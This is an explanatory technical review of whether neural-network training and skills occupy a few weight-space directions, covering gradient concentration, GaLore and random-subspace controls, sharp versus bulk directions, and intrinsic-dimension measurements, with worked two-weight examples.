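# Low-rank gradient directions and how neural networks store general skills

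## Background: weights, gradients and directions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. Large language models have billions of weights, but the changes may be simple enough to describe with far fewer numbers. For example, if thousands of weights always move together in the same proportions, one number can describe how far they have moved. A fixed pattern of change like this is called a direction in weight space. The idea that training runs mostly along a few directions goes back at least to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). A further hypothesis is that a network's general abilities, such as following a sentence or doing arithmetic, also sit in a few directions.

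Training a network on something new tends to damage its existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If those abilities occupy a few known directions, an engineer could protect them by removing those directions from every later update. The same method could be used to remove a dangerous behaviour, such as a readiness to explain how to make a weapon. Changing the model only outside the protected directions should leave its other abilities intact. If that guess about directions is wrong, both plans can fail without anyone noticing. The protected directions may never have mattered, or the dangerous behaviour may depend on the same directions as everything else, so that protecting them preserves the behaviour too.

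### Weights, loss and gradient

Most of a network's weights are in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by its matrix W and passes on the result. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly input j affects output i. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1), which has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged, without mixing the two.

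The four weights of diag(3, 1) can be written in a row as (3, 0, 0, 1), which is a point in four-dimensional space. In the same way, the weights of a seven-billion-weight model are a point in a seven-billion-dimensional space. A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by combining a given set of directions.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so the gradient G of a weight matrix W is a matrix of the same shape. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope, replacing W with W − ηG, where η is the step size. In practice, each step uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data called a minibatch. Consecutive gradients therefore differ partly because they come from different samples.

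### Rank, energy and angles

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern of inputs, v, and produces one pattern of outputs, u. The singular value σ is its strength, and by convention the strongest piece comes first. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. For example, diag(3, 1) has rank two. A piece of strength 3 connects the first input to the first output, and a piece of strength 1 connects the second input to the second output. Dropping the weaker piece leaves diag(3, 0), and no rank-one matrix is closer to the original.

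The squares of the entries of diag(3, 1) add up to 9 + 1 = 10, which is the matrix's squared norm, often called its energy. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) uses the word in this sense. The squared singular values add up to the same total, so the stronger piece has 9/10, or 90%, of the energy. Strictly, diag(3, 1) has the highest rank a two-by-two matrix can have, but most of its energy lies in one direction. Researchers usually mean something like this when they describe a matrix as low-rank.

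The percentage depends on how size is measured. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses squared norms, which give 90% here. Zakarin and Singh's alignment coefficient is a ratio of unsquared norms, which would give 95%, the square root of 0.9. *No Subspace to Track* (Thomas, 2026) uses squared norms and also the sum of singular values, which gives 75%.

Projecting a matrix onto a subspace keeps the part inside the subspace and discards the rest. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, multiplying a gradient G by UUᵀ projects it, and the share of its energy that remains is ‖UUᵀG‖² / ‖G‖². For example, projecting diag(3, 1) onto the first coordinate gives diag(3, 0), which keeps 90% of the energy. The baseline for this share is a random subspace, which captures k/d of the energy on average if it has k of the space's d dimensions.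 Keeping 90% is therefore not very surprising for one direction out of two, where chance gives 50%, but it would need an explanation for ten directions out of a million, where chance gives 0.001%.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. An angle of zero means the subspaces share a direction, and if all the angles are 90 degrees, the subspaces are perpendicular. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compute these angles between a weight matrix's leading directions before and after fine-tuning, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) applies them to pairs of gradients. The angles depend on how many directions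 one keeps from each matrix. The strongest directions of diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) are 90 degrees apart, but if one keeps two directions from each, both subspaces are the whole plane and the angles are zero.

When singular values are nearly equal, a trace of noise can determine which singular directions the SVD returns. In diag(1, 1), for example, every pair of perpendicular directions is equally valid. The subspace spanned by the top k singular directions is well defined only if the kth singular value is clearly larger than the next one.

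"Few directions" can also refer to one matrix or to a whole training run. As a matrix, diag(3, 1) has two directions, each a rank-one piece. Written out as the vector (3, 0, 0, 1), it is a single direction in the space of all four weights. Any single gradient, however complicated, is likewise one direction in the space of all weights. For a run, "few directions" therefore means that many gradients stay inside one small subspace, which low rank does not guarantee. Every gradient in a run could have rank one, and together they could still span the entire space if the rank-one piece were different each time.

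### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian describes how fast that slope changes. The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector.

Suppose diag(3, 1) is now the Hessian of a network with two weights, x and y, and loss ½(3x² + y²). The loss curves three times as strongly along x as along y. The gradient is (3x, y), so at the point (1, 1) it is (3, 1), with 90% of its energy along x, the sharp direction. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 3η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.7, x changes sign and grows in magnitude by 10% at every step, while y shrinks by 70%. The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole network.

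The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to write out, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. Researchers instead estimate its top few eigenvectors or use a substitute such as the Fisher matrix, which is computed from products of gradients of the model's log-probabilities.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Most of its broad abilities come from this stage. Fine-tuning then adapts the model, usually in one of two ways.

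In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers, and an automatic check scores them, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two formulas are similar. The SFT loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each token of the example answer. The basic RLVR update uses the gradient of the same sum, computed for an answer the model sampled and multiplied by the reward, so an answer with reward zero contributes nothing. Many practical recipes score each answer relative to others for the same question, so a below-average answer moves the weights in the opposite direction. The RLVR objective, as Zhu and colleagues write it, can also include a penalty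 for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, though some recipes set this penalty to zero.

Either kind of training can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freezes the original matrix and trains only an addition to it:

W' = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r, B is r by k, and their product has rank at most r. The number of trainable weights falls from dk to r(d + k), a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, that is 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The number doesn't fall for a two-by-two matrix, because even rank one needs 1 × (2 + 2) = 4 weights. One of the two factors starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

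LoRA limits how many directions each matrix's update can use, and training chooses which ones. The rank-one matrices do not form a subspace, since diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one but their sum has rank two. A successful LoRA run is evidence that some small set of directions is enough, but not evidence for any particular set. In this respect LoRA differs from the optimizers Thomas studies, which compute a gradient's leading directions and project onto them.

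### Three objects called "dominant"

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "dominant". Deng and colleagues describe a loss that is "steep along a few dominant directions", meaning the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, call the span of those eigenvectors the dominant subspace, and *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* uses the word the same way in its title. "Sharp directions" is a less ambiguous name for these eigenvectors, and everything perpendicular to them is usually called "the bulk".

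Morris and colleagues use "dominant singular directions of W" to mean the top singular directions of the trained weight matrix. These are principal weight directions, which can be computed from the weights alone, without data or a loss function. In *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025), "dominant directions" are the top singular directions of a gradient. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the SVD of the difference between the weights before and after training. Directions from a gradient or from such a difference are leading update directions.

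| Name | Computed from | What is large along it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp directions | The Hessian of the loss | Curvature |
| Principal weight directions | The trained weight matrix | The weights themselves |
| Leading update directions | A gradient, or the change in weights | The change |

The principal weight direction, the sharp directions and the gradient can all differ, even in a two-by-two matrix. Suppose a layer has the weight matrix diag(3, 1) and two inputs that vary independently around zero, with an average square of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The layer's only error is that its second output should also depend on the first input but doesn't. The loss is half the squared error. The principal weight direction is the top-left weight, the 3. The sharp directions are the two weights in the right-hand column, because the curvature of this loss depends on the size of the inputs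 and not on the weights. The gradient is nonzero only at the bottom-left weight, because that is the only weight that is wrong.

This example is constructed. In a real network the same data shaped both the weights and the curvature, so some overlap between them would not be surprising, but it has to be measured, which takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues use "principal weights", the largest entries left after a low-rank approximation of W, as a proxy for high curvature, because computing the curvature directly would take too much compute for long chains of reasoning. They support the proxy with earlier perturbation experiments. The choice is reasonable, but any conclusion about curvature reached this way depends on how accurate the proxy is, and it picks the wrong weight in the constructed example.

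### Four claims and how to test them

"Skills sit in a few directions" can mean at least four things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

The weakest claim, the concentration claim, is that gradients, or the total change in weights, have most of their energy in a few directions. Researchers can test it by observation alone. They record gradients during training, compute the share of the energy inside the candidate subspace, and compare it with the share expected for a random subspace of the same size.

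The sufficiency claim is that training inside those directions is enough to reach nearly full performance. This does not follow from the gradient being concentrated in them. For example, if the loss is ½(3x² + y²) and training starts at (1, 1), the initial loss is 2 and 90% of the gradient's energy lies along x. Training x alone lowers the loss only to 0.5, which is 75% of the possible improvement. The gap is larger in a steeper valley. With a curvature of 100 along x and a start at (0.1, 1), x has 99% of the gradient's energy, but training along x alone achieves only half the possible improvement. Training in one direction can also be sufficient when the gradient is not concentrated there. If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, a and b, the gradient splits evenly between them, but training a alone can bring the loss to zero.

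The direct test of sufficiency is to confine training to the chosen directions and compare the result with ordinary training. If the directions are random, the smallest number that reaches a set share of full performance is the intrinsic dimension. Another design trains the model normally and cuts the update down afterwards. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) keeps the top 1% of singular directions in the update to each attention and feed-forward matrix, rescales what is left to the original norm, adds it to the starting model and measures the recovered gain:

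(accuracy with the reduced update − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with the full update − starting accuracy)

For an update of diag(3, 1), keeping only the larger direction and rescaling to the original size gives roughly diag(3.16, 0). Rescaling allows a comparison between updates of equal size, but it also makes the change along the kept direction larger than it was in training, which could partly explain a good score. A good score also would not show that training could have found the reduced update if it had been restricted to the kept directions from the start.

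The sharing claim is that different tasks use the same few directions. Suppose one task's gradient is (3, 1) and another's is (1, 3). Each has 90% of its energy in one coordinate, so concentration holds for both, but the coordinates differ, so sharing fails. Now let the second gradient be (−3, 1). Both tasks now concentrate in the first coordinate, but their gradients have opposite signs there, so progress on one undoes progress on the other. Two tasks can therefore have overlapping subspaces without sharing a skill. Overlap can be tested by finding the leading directions for several tasks separately and comparing them. Hu and colleagues give a score that, for subspaces of equal size, is the average squared cosine of the principal angles and runs from 0 to 1. The score should be compared with a floor, the overlap of random subspaces, and a ceiling, the overlap of two estimates for the same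 task. Thomas gets the second kind of control by splitting a single minibatch in half and comparing the leading gradient directions of the two halves.

The necessity claim is that removing the directions destroys general ability. Sufficiency does not imply necessity, because a network can store the same ability more than once. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a + b is at least 1, and training has left both at 1. Training a alone would have been enough, but deleting a now does no harm, because b is still 1. To test necessity, one deletes the directions from a trained model and runs it on a wide range of tasks. The test is difficult to control because almost any large deletion would hurt. Deleting the first direction of diag(3, 1), for example, removes 90% of the layer's energy, so the result has to be compared with that of an equally large change made elsewhere. It also matters which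 tasks fail, because a model that can no longer produce grammatical text will fail a reasoning test whether or not the deleted directions had anything to do with reasoning.

Shielding also requires that general ability not depend on directions outside the protected set, which none of the four claims establishes. Even if general ability collapses when the protected directions are deleted, it may depend on other directions too, and an update restricted to those can still damage it. Deleting the protected directions cannot reveal this dependence. An experiment can test for it by moving the weights a long way in the remaining directions, with no change along the protected ones, and measuring which abilities survive.

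## Where gradients point during training and which part reduces the loss

The concentration claim is mostly true, and the arithmetic of a single layer explains much of it. For each token, the layer multiplies an input vector a, the activation, by its weight matrix W. Training then works backwards through the network and finds an error vector δ for the same token, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. The token's contribution to the gradient is the outer product δaᵀ, a rank-one matrix with δᵢaⱼ in row i and column j. The full gradient is the sum over all the tokens in the minibatch:

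G = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + …

A language model's minibatch usually has far more tokens than the matrix has rows, so this sum could have full rank. It tends to be nearly low-rank because the activations resemble one another, and so do the errors. Similar activations can be enough to concentrate the gradient, even when the errors are orthogonal. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) and errors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient then has rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). The squares of its entries sum to 20, and 18 of that, or 90%, comes from the first column.

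Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured how much activations and errors cluster in a few directions in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the 50 strongest activation directions at the attention layers held 44% of the activations' energy on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. The errors at the layers' output matrices clustered even more tightly, with 57% to 74% of their variance in 50 directions.

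Ruscio and Thompson then trained copies of the model for 128 steps on ordinary text, on example answers, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, the top 50 activation directions held about 49% of the raw gradient's energy for ordinary text and 37% for the other two. These are 10 and 7.6 times the share expected by chance. To find the source of this concentration, they paired each error vector with the activation of a randomly chosen token. The multiples barely changed, to 9.8 and 7.9. This shuffling breaks the link between each error and its input, so the concentration in these matrices must come from the activations themselves. Two tasks that use similar text could therefore have overlapping gradients even if they teach unrelated skills.

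The concentration is also weaker in the weight updates than in the gradients. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. In the same experiment, the share of Adam's steps in the top activation directions was only 5.9 and 3.1 times what would be expected by chance. Across 14 comparisons of released models before and after alignment training, the share of the weight change in those directions averaged 2.08 times chance, which is about 2.5% of the total change for a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

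Gradients may also lose rank over time. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues this for a simplified class of networks in which a layer's gradient is an average of terms A − BWC. If A, B and C stay fixed, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies each component of the gradient by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature along that component. With a small enough step size, the steep components shrink fastest, so the gradient is increasingly made up of the few flattest ones. In a real network A, B and C change during training, so this can hold only approximately and for a while. The argument also leaves out minibatch noise, which matters a great deal.

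### GaLore and the random control

Zhao and colleagues used the low rank of gradients to save memory. Adam's two running averages take up twice as much space as the weights, and for a seven-billion-weight model they estimate 14 GB for the weights and another 42 GB for the gradients and averages. Their method, GaLore, compresses the gradient before Adam processes it. For a weight matrix with no more rows than columns, it works as follows:

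1. Every 200 steps or so, take the SVD of the current minibatch's gradient G and keep its top r left singular vectors as the columns of a matrix P.
2. At each step, compute the compressed gradient R = PᵀG, which has only r rows.
3. Run Adam on R, so that both running averages are the size of R.
4. Multiply Adam's output by P to return it to full size, rescale it, and add it to W.

Between two refreshes of P, the weight matrix can change only in r output directions. Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues prove in *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) that training between refreshes is equivalent to LoRA with one of its two factors frozen. But each refresh selects a new subspace, and the changes add up, so the total update can reach full rank. The optimizer review *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) therefore treats GaLore as a way to train all the weights with less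 memory rather than as a kind of adapter.

GaLore performed almost as well as ordinary training in its original tests, which measured perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A LLaMA model with one billion weights reached a perplexity of 15.64 with GaLore, 15.56 with ordinary training and 19.21 with LoRA, using 512 directions out of 2,048. At seven billion weights, perplexity was 14.65 with GaLore and 14.61 without it.

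Replacing P with random directions tests whether the leading update directions are where a language model learns. Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues ran this control at two model sizes, refreshing the directions every 200 steps.

| Training method | Perplexity, 200M weights | Perplexity, 1.3B weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.58 | 12.44 |
| Leading gradient directions (GaLore) | 21.34 | 13.62 |
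| Random Gaussian directions | 20.57 | 13.88 |
| Random perpendicular directions | 20.13 | 13.71 |

Random directions did better than those from the SVD in the smaller model and slightly worse in the larger one. The SVD reproduces the gradient more accurately than a random projection of the same size, but Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues found that this accuracy did not predict how well the model trained. All the compressed methods were clearly worse than ordinary training, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

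In *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training*, Sahar Rajabi, Nayeema Nonta and Sirisha Rambhatla measured how much of the gradient a leading subspace keeps while a one-billion-weight LLaMA model trains. After an early decline, 1,024 directions kept 70% to 80% of the gradient's norm, and 256 directions kept 40% to 50%. The norms are unsquared, which raises the chance level. If the layers are 2,048 wide, as in Zhao and colleagues' model of that size, random subspaces would keep about 71% and 35%, so the leading subspace held only a little more of the gradient than a random one would.

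They then built two optimizers that choose subspaces at random. GrassWalk moves from one subspace to a nearby one, and GrassJump draws a new one each time. After 10,000 steps, the one-billion-weight model had a loss of 3.86 with GrassWalk and 3.87 with GrassJump. The loss was 3.89 with SubTrack++, the best of the methods that track the leading directions, and 6.17 with GaLore. These runs were short, and a loss of 3.87 is a perplexity of about 48, three times what Zhao and colleagues reached at that size. But in a seven-billion-weight model after 100,000 steps, GrassJump was still level with SubTrack++, at 3.34 against 3.36.

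Random directions did as well as the leading gradient directions only after two corrections. The first converts Adam's running averages to the new subspace at every switch. The second rescales the discarded part of the gradient and adds it back to the update, which addresses a weakness that *Fira* (2024) had identified in GaLore. GrassJump's success with these corrections shows that the choice of subspace for Adam's averages matters little, as long as the subspace keeps changing. When it never changed, the loss was 5.06. The result does not show that a model can learn inside a random subspace, because the corrections let the weights move in every direction at every step.

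In private training, a more extreme case, engineers limit the size of each example's gradient and add noise so that the model doesn't reveal individual training examples. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) shows that this flattens the gradient's singular values and removes its low-rank structure. The paper's method projects gradients onto random directions and outperforms a private version of GaLore, but it also adds the noise at a different stage, which could account for some of the gain.

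*GaLore 2* (2025), a successor to GaLore, uses randomness but keeps the leading directions, which it approximates quickly with a randomized SVD. This matches the original's results and is 15 times faster than an exact SVD, which took up to 20 minutes per refresh for a model with seven billion weights.

### The tiny subspace

GaLore takes its directions from the gradient itself. An older line of work compares the gradient with the sharp directions, the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer trained small image classifiers with SGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), which each have ten classes. The share of the gradient's energy in the top ten eigenvectors started small and rose quickly to nearly 1 during training.

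They chose the top ten eigenvectors because Levent Sagun and colleagues had found that a classifier's Hessian has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. The subspace spanned by these ten also changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the subspace of the next ten kept changing.

They argued from this that learning itself might happen in the tiny subspace. To a first approximation, a gradient step of size η lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of ‖g‖² lies in ten directions, a step along only those ten directions should lower the loss nearly as much. They noted that this assumes the linear approximation is valid.

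In one of their controls, they gave the images random labels, so the network could only memorize. A proxy for the gradient's alignment with the sharp directions still came to 0.86, about what they estimated for a random vector lying entirely within those directions. The gradient can therefore concentrate there without the network learning a general skill, which counts against looking for skills in those directions.

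### A valley with two weights

The linear approximation can fail badly even with two weights. Take the loss

L = (100x² + y²)/2

and start at x = 0.05 and y = 1 with a step size of 0.02. The gradient is (100x, y) = (5, 1), so x has 25/26 of its energy, or about 96%. But x contributes only 0.125 to the loss and y contributes 0.5, which is 80% of the total.

Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, so x flips between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The same step multiplies y by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. After 100 steps, y is about 0.13 and the loss has fallen from 0.625 to 0.134, entirely because y shrank. The gradient has become even more concentrated in x, which now holds more than 99.9% of its energy.

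Keeping only the x part of each update leaves the loss at 0.625. Keeping only the y part leaves x at 0.05 instead of flipping it, and the loss after 100 steps is 0.134, the same as in ordinary training.

The linear approximation predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 0.02 × 26 = 0.52. The actual drop is 0.0198. The slope along x accounts for 0.5 of the predicted drop, but the step crosses the valley floor and ends at the same height on the other side, so the curvature cancels all of it.

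### Training without the sharp directions

Song and colleagues ran this comparison on real networks. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences from SST-2, labeled positive or negative. The sharp directions were the top ten eigenvectors for the image tasks and the top two for the reviews. Once these directions accounted for about 95% of the gradient's norm (90% of its energy), they switched to one of two modified versions of SGD. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update along the sharp directions, and Bulk-SGD keeps only the rest. They recomputed the sharp directions at every step of Dom-SGD, so an outdated subspace cannot explain the results.

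Dom-SGD's training loss stopped falling and in the long run rose slowly. Bulk-SGD, which throws away most of every update, reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did. Both networks still had plenty of room to improve at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the transformer.

The alignment can arise in two ways. The first, shown in the two-weight example, occurs with a large step size. In full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the top curvature tends to rise until it reaches 2/η (100 in the example), and then the weights bounce across the valley. The second occurs with a small step size. The weights would settle on the valley floor, but minibatch noise keeps pushing them a little way up the walls, where the slope is steep and points back down. Song and colleagues tested the role of noise by switching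 from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training with a small step size. The alignment immediately fell to almost zero, and it came back when they switched the other way. Yet the two methods took the weights along almost the same path.

This also resolves the apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues' argument, in which the gradient shrinks towards flat directions. Without noise or bouncing, the steep part of the gradient does disappear first.

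Adam's updates align less with the sharp directions, but training still stalled when Song and colleagues kept only the part of each update along those directions. They also computed an effective step size for the sharp directions and for the bulk, which measures how far the weights moved against that part of the gradient relative to its size. For the review transformer, plain gradient descent had an effective step size of 0.01 in both. Adam with momentum had 0.0004 along the sharp directions and 2.66 in the bulk. Among the methods they compared, those with a larger effective step size in the bulk trained faster.

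### What the sharp part does

The sharp part of the update has some use. Zakarin and Singh tried the switch at different times and found that Dom-SGD could still make progress if it began very early. When it began at step 30, the network kept learning until about step 50. They also trained networks with Bulk-SGD from the first step. This often matched ordinary SGD, but at larger step sizes the loss could diverge because the curvature kept rising instead of levelling off. The sharp part of the update seems to limit the curvature.

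They also varied the size of the two parts separately on CIFAR-10 images. Putting more weight on the bulk lowered training loss, but accuracy on new images was highest with relatively more weight on the sharp part. Accuracy on new data is more relevant to general skills than training loss, which is the measure in Song and colleagues' main comparison. The sharp directions may therefore contribute to generalization, though the evidence comes from small networks.

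Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, built an optimizer that shrinks the sharp part of each update and enlarges the bulk part. In a small transformer, changing the size of the sharp part affected how often the loss spiked but hardly affected the speed of learning. Tripling the bulk part sped up learning, while tripling the whole update made training diverge. The optimizer pretrained LLaMA models of 72 million and 134 million weights about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Of these experiments, this is the closest to real language-model training, but the evidence is indirect because the method only estimates the sharp directions and never removes them entirely.

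Computing Hessian eigenvectors is slow, so Zhou and colleagues estimate them from recent updates using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the two-weight example, the x gradient alternates between 5 and −5 while the y gradient falls slowly from 1, so PCA picks out x. Applying PCA to gradients collected over a training run is a natural way to look for a model's "skill directions", but the top few components can be directions in which the weights are only bouncing back and forth.

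Distributed training shows a similar pattern. In Local SGD, several computers, called workers, start from the same weights, take a few steps on different data and then average their weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, used four workers that averaged every five steps, on the same three kinds of task as Song and colleagues. Training stalled when they kept only the sharp part of the averaged update, but closely tracked ordinary Local SGD when they kept only the bulk part. Just before each averaging, the workers' weights differed largely along the sharp directions, where minibatch noise tends to be strongest.

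### A different "bulk"

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found that training inside the bulk fails, which looks like the opposite result. They took a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of digits, and computed how its final weights would change if its starting weights were slightly different. The training Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and its singular values are the factors by which training magnifies or shrinks small changes to the starting weights.

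About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left displacements in those directions almost unchanged. Belrose and Scherlis call the span of these directions the bulk. Moving the trained weights along them had virtually no effect on the network's answers for ordinary test digits but changed its answers for white noise. When training was confined to the bulk, the network could not learn until the subspace was expanded to include around 4,000 directions. It could learn when confined to about 300 of the directions that training shrinks most, or to about 1,000 of those it magnifies most.

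The two bulks are different subspaces. To see the difference, suppose the valley example has a third weight, z, that doesn't affect the loss. With a step size of 0.005, x halves at every step and y shrinks by 0.5%. Moving the starting point by one unit along x, y or z then moves the endpoint after 1,000 steps by essentially 0, 0.007 or 1, respectively. Song and colleagues' bulk is everything except the sharpest direction, so it contains both y and z, and training there reduces the loss because y affects it. Belrose and Scherlis's bulk contains only z, so training there doesn't reduce the loss. In the digit network, removing the ten sharpest directions would leave 4,800, far more than the 300 that are enough to train it.

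So both results can be true, with most of the learning happening in directions that are neither the very steepest nor completely flat. Three hundred directions is only 6% of the number of weights in the network. The next section looks at how well random directions do, which determines whether 300 is impressively few.

Belrose and Scherlis also found that networks with different random starting weights had similar bulks, as did a network trained on shuffled labels. Training on white noise left hardly any bulk. As with the transformer gradients, the structure depends mainly on the inputs and much less on what the network has to learn about them.

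### Skills that leave no gradient

A gradient reflects what a model still gets wrong. If a model already adds two-digit numbers perfectly, its loss on addition is close to the minimum and the gradient is close to zero, however many weights the skill depends on. In the valley example, the gradient is also zero at x = y = 0, where the loss is lowest. Recording gradients can show where training is currently pushing the weights and whether two tasks are pushing them in opposite directions, but it cannot locate a skill the model has already mastered.

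Even for a skill the model is still learning, the gradient does not show which weights could store it. Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. Adapting only the matrices that control attention, where the gradients followed the activations closely, gave 83% of the improvement from adapting every group. Adapting only the output matrices gave 98%, and adapting only the remaining matrices worked as well as adapting all the groups together.

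The loss remains curved after a network has learned a skill. Its gradient is zero at the minimum, but the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away in some directions, which is why these sharp directions matter again when new training damages old skills.

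## Training a model through a handful of free numbers

Whether Belrose and Scherlis's 300 directions are impressively few depends on how many random directions would do the same job. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, found a way to count them. They write a network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training adjusts only z, so the weights can move only within a random d-dimensional subspace around the starting point. Li and colleagues repeat the training with increasing values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension. They chose 90% because, with a stricter threshold, tiny changes in accuracy could greatly change the measured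 dimension.

### A thousand weights and ten constraints

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with a toy problem. Suppose 1,000 weights fall into ten groups of 100, and the loss is zero when the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 perpendicular directions without changing any of the ten sums. Subtracting these from the total of 1,000 gives an intrinsic dimension of 10.

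Ten random directions are enough because each group's sum changes linearly with z, so reaching the ten targets means solving ten linear equations in d unknowns. Ten random directions almost certainly give exactly one solution, and nine almost certainly give none.

The toy problem has ten special directions. Moving along one of them raises all the weights of one group together, and the gradient always lies in the subspace the ten span. Training in a random subspace works even if it contains none of them, because each random direction overlaps slightly with that span (on average, about 1% of its squared length lies there). But the weights have to move farther than in ordinary training, typically almost 50 times as far with ten random directions and about three times as far with 100.

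An intrinsic dimension of ten therefore means that the task puts ten constraints on the weights. It doesn't identify the ten special directions or show where the network stores a skill.

In a real network, the solutions need not form an infinite flat plane. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. For an infinite flat set, this is the number of constraints. For any bounded set, it is the full number of weights, because a plane of lower dimension can miss the set, as a random line can miss a disc. Measurements avoid this problem by accepting approximate solutions, so their results depend on the tolerance chosen.

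How many free numbers a model needs also depends on where training starts, as *The Goldilocks Zone* shows. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* finds that the chance of success jumps from 0 to 1 as d, the number of free numbers, passes a threshold, and that this threshold is lower when the starting loss is lower.

### How many numbers real tasks need

Li and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of several tasks:

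| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a simulated pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| MNIST digits with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |

A network can learn to read digits by adjusting only a few hundred free numbers along random directions, so the 300 directions that Belrose and Scherlis selected are not impressively few. The comparison is rough because they used a smaller network and smaller images.

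The number of weights had little effect on the intrinsic dimension. Across 20 fully connected digit-recognition networks, the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of random subspace made little difference.

Unlike the concentration of gradients in the sharp directions, intrinsic dimension distinguishes learning from memorizing. The same network needed only 750 numbers to learn the real labels but 190,000 to memorize 50,000 random ones, or 3.8 numbers per random label.

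*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, starting from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. In one of the tasks, MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, reached 90% of full performance on this task with 207 free numbers. These included one number per layer to scale that layer's share of the update. Without this scaling, it needed 322.

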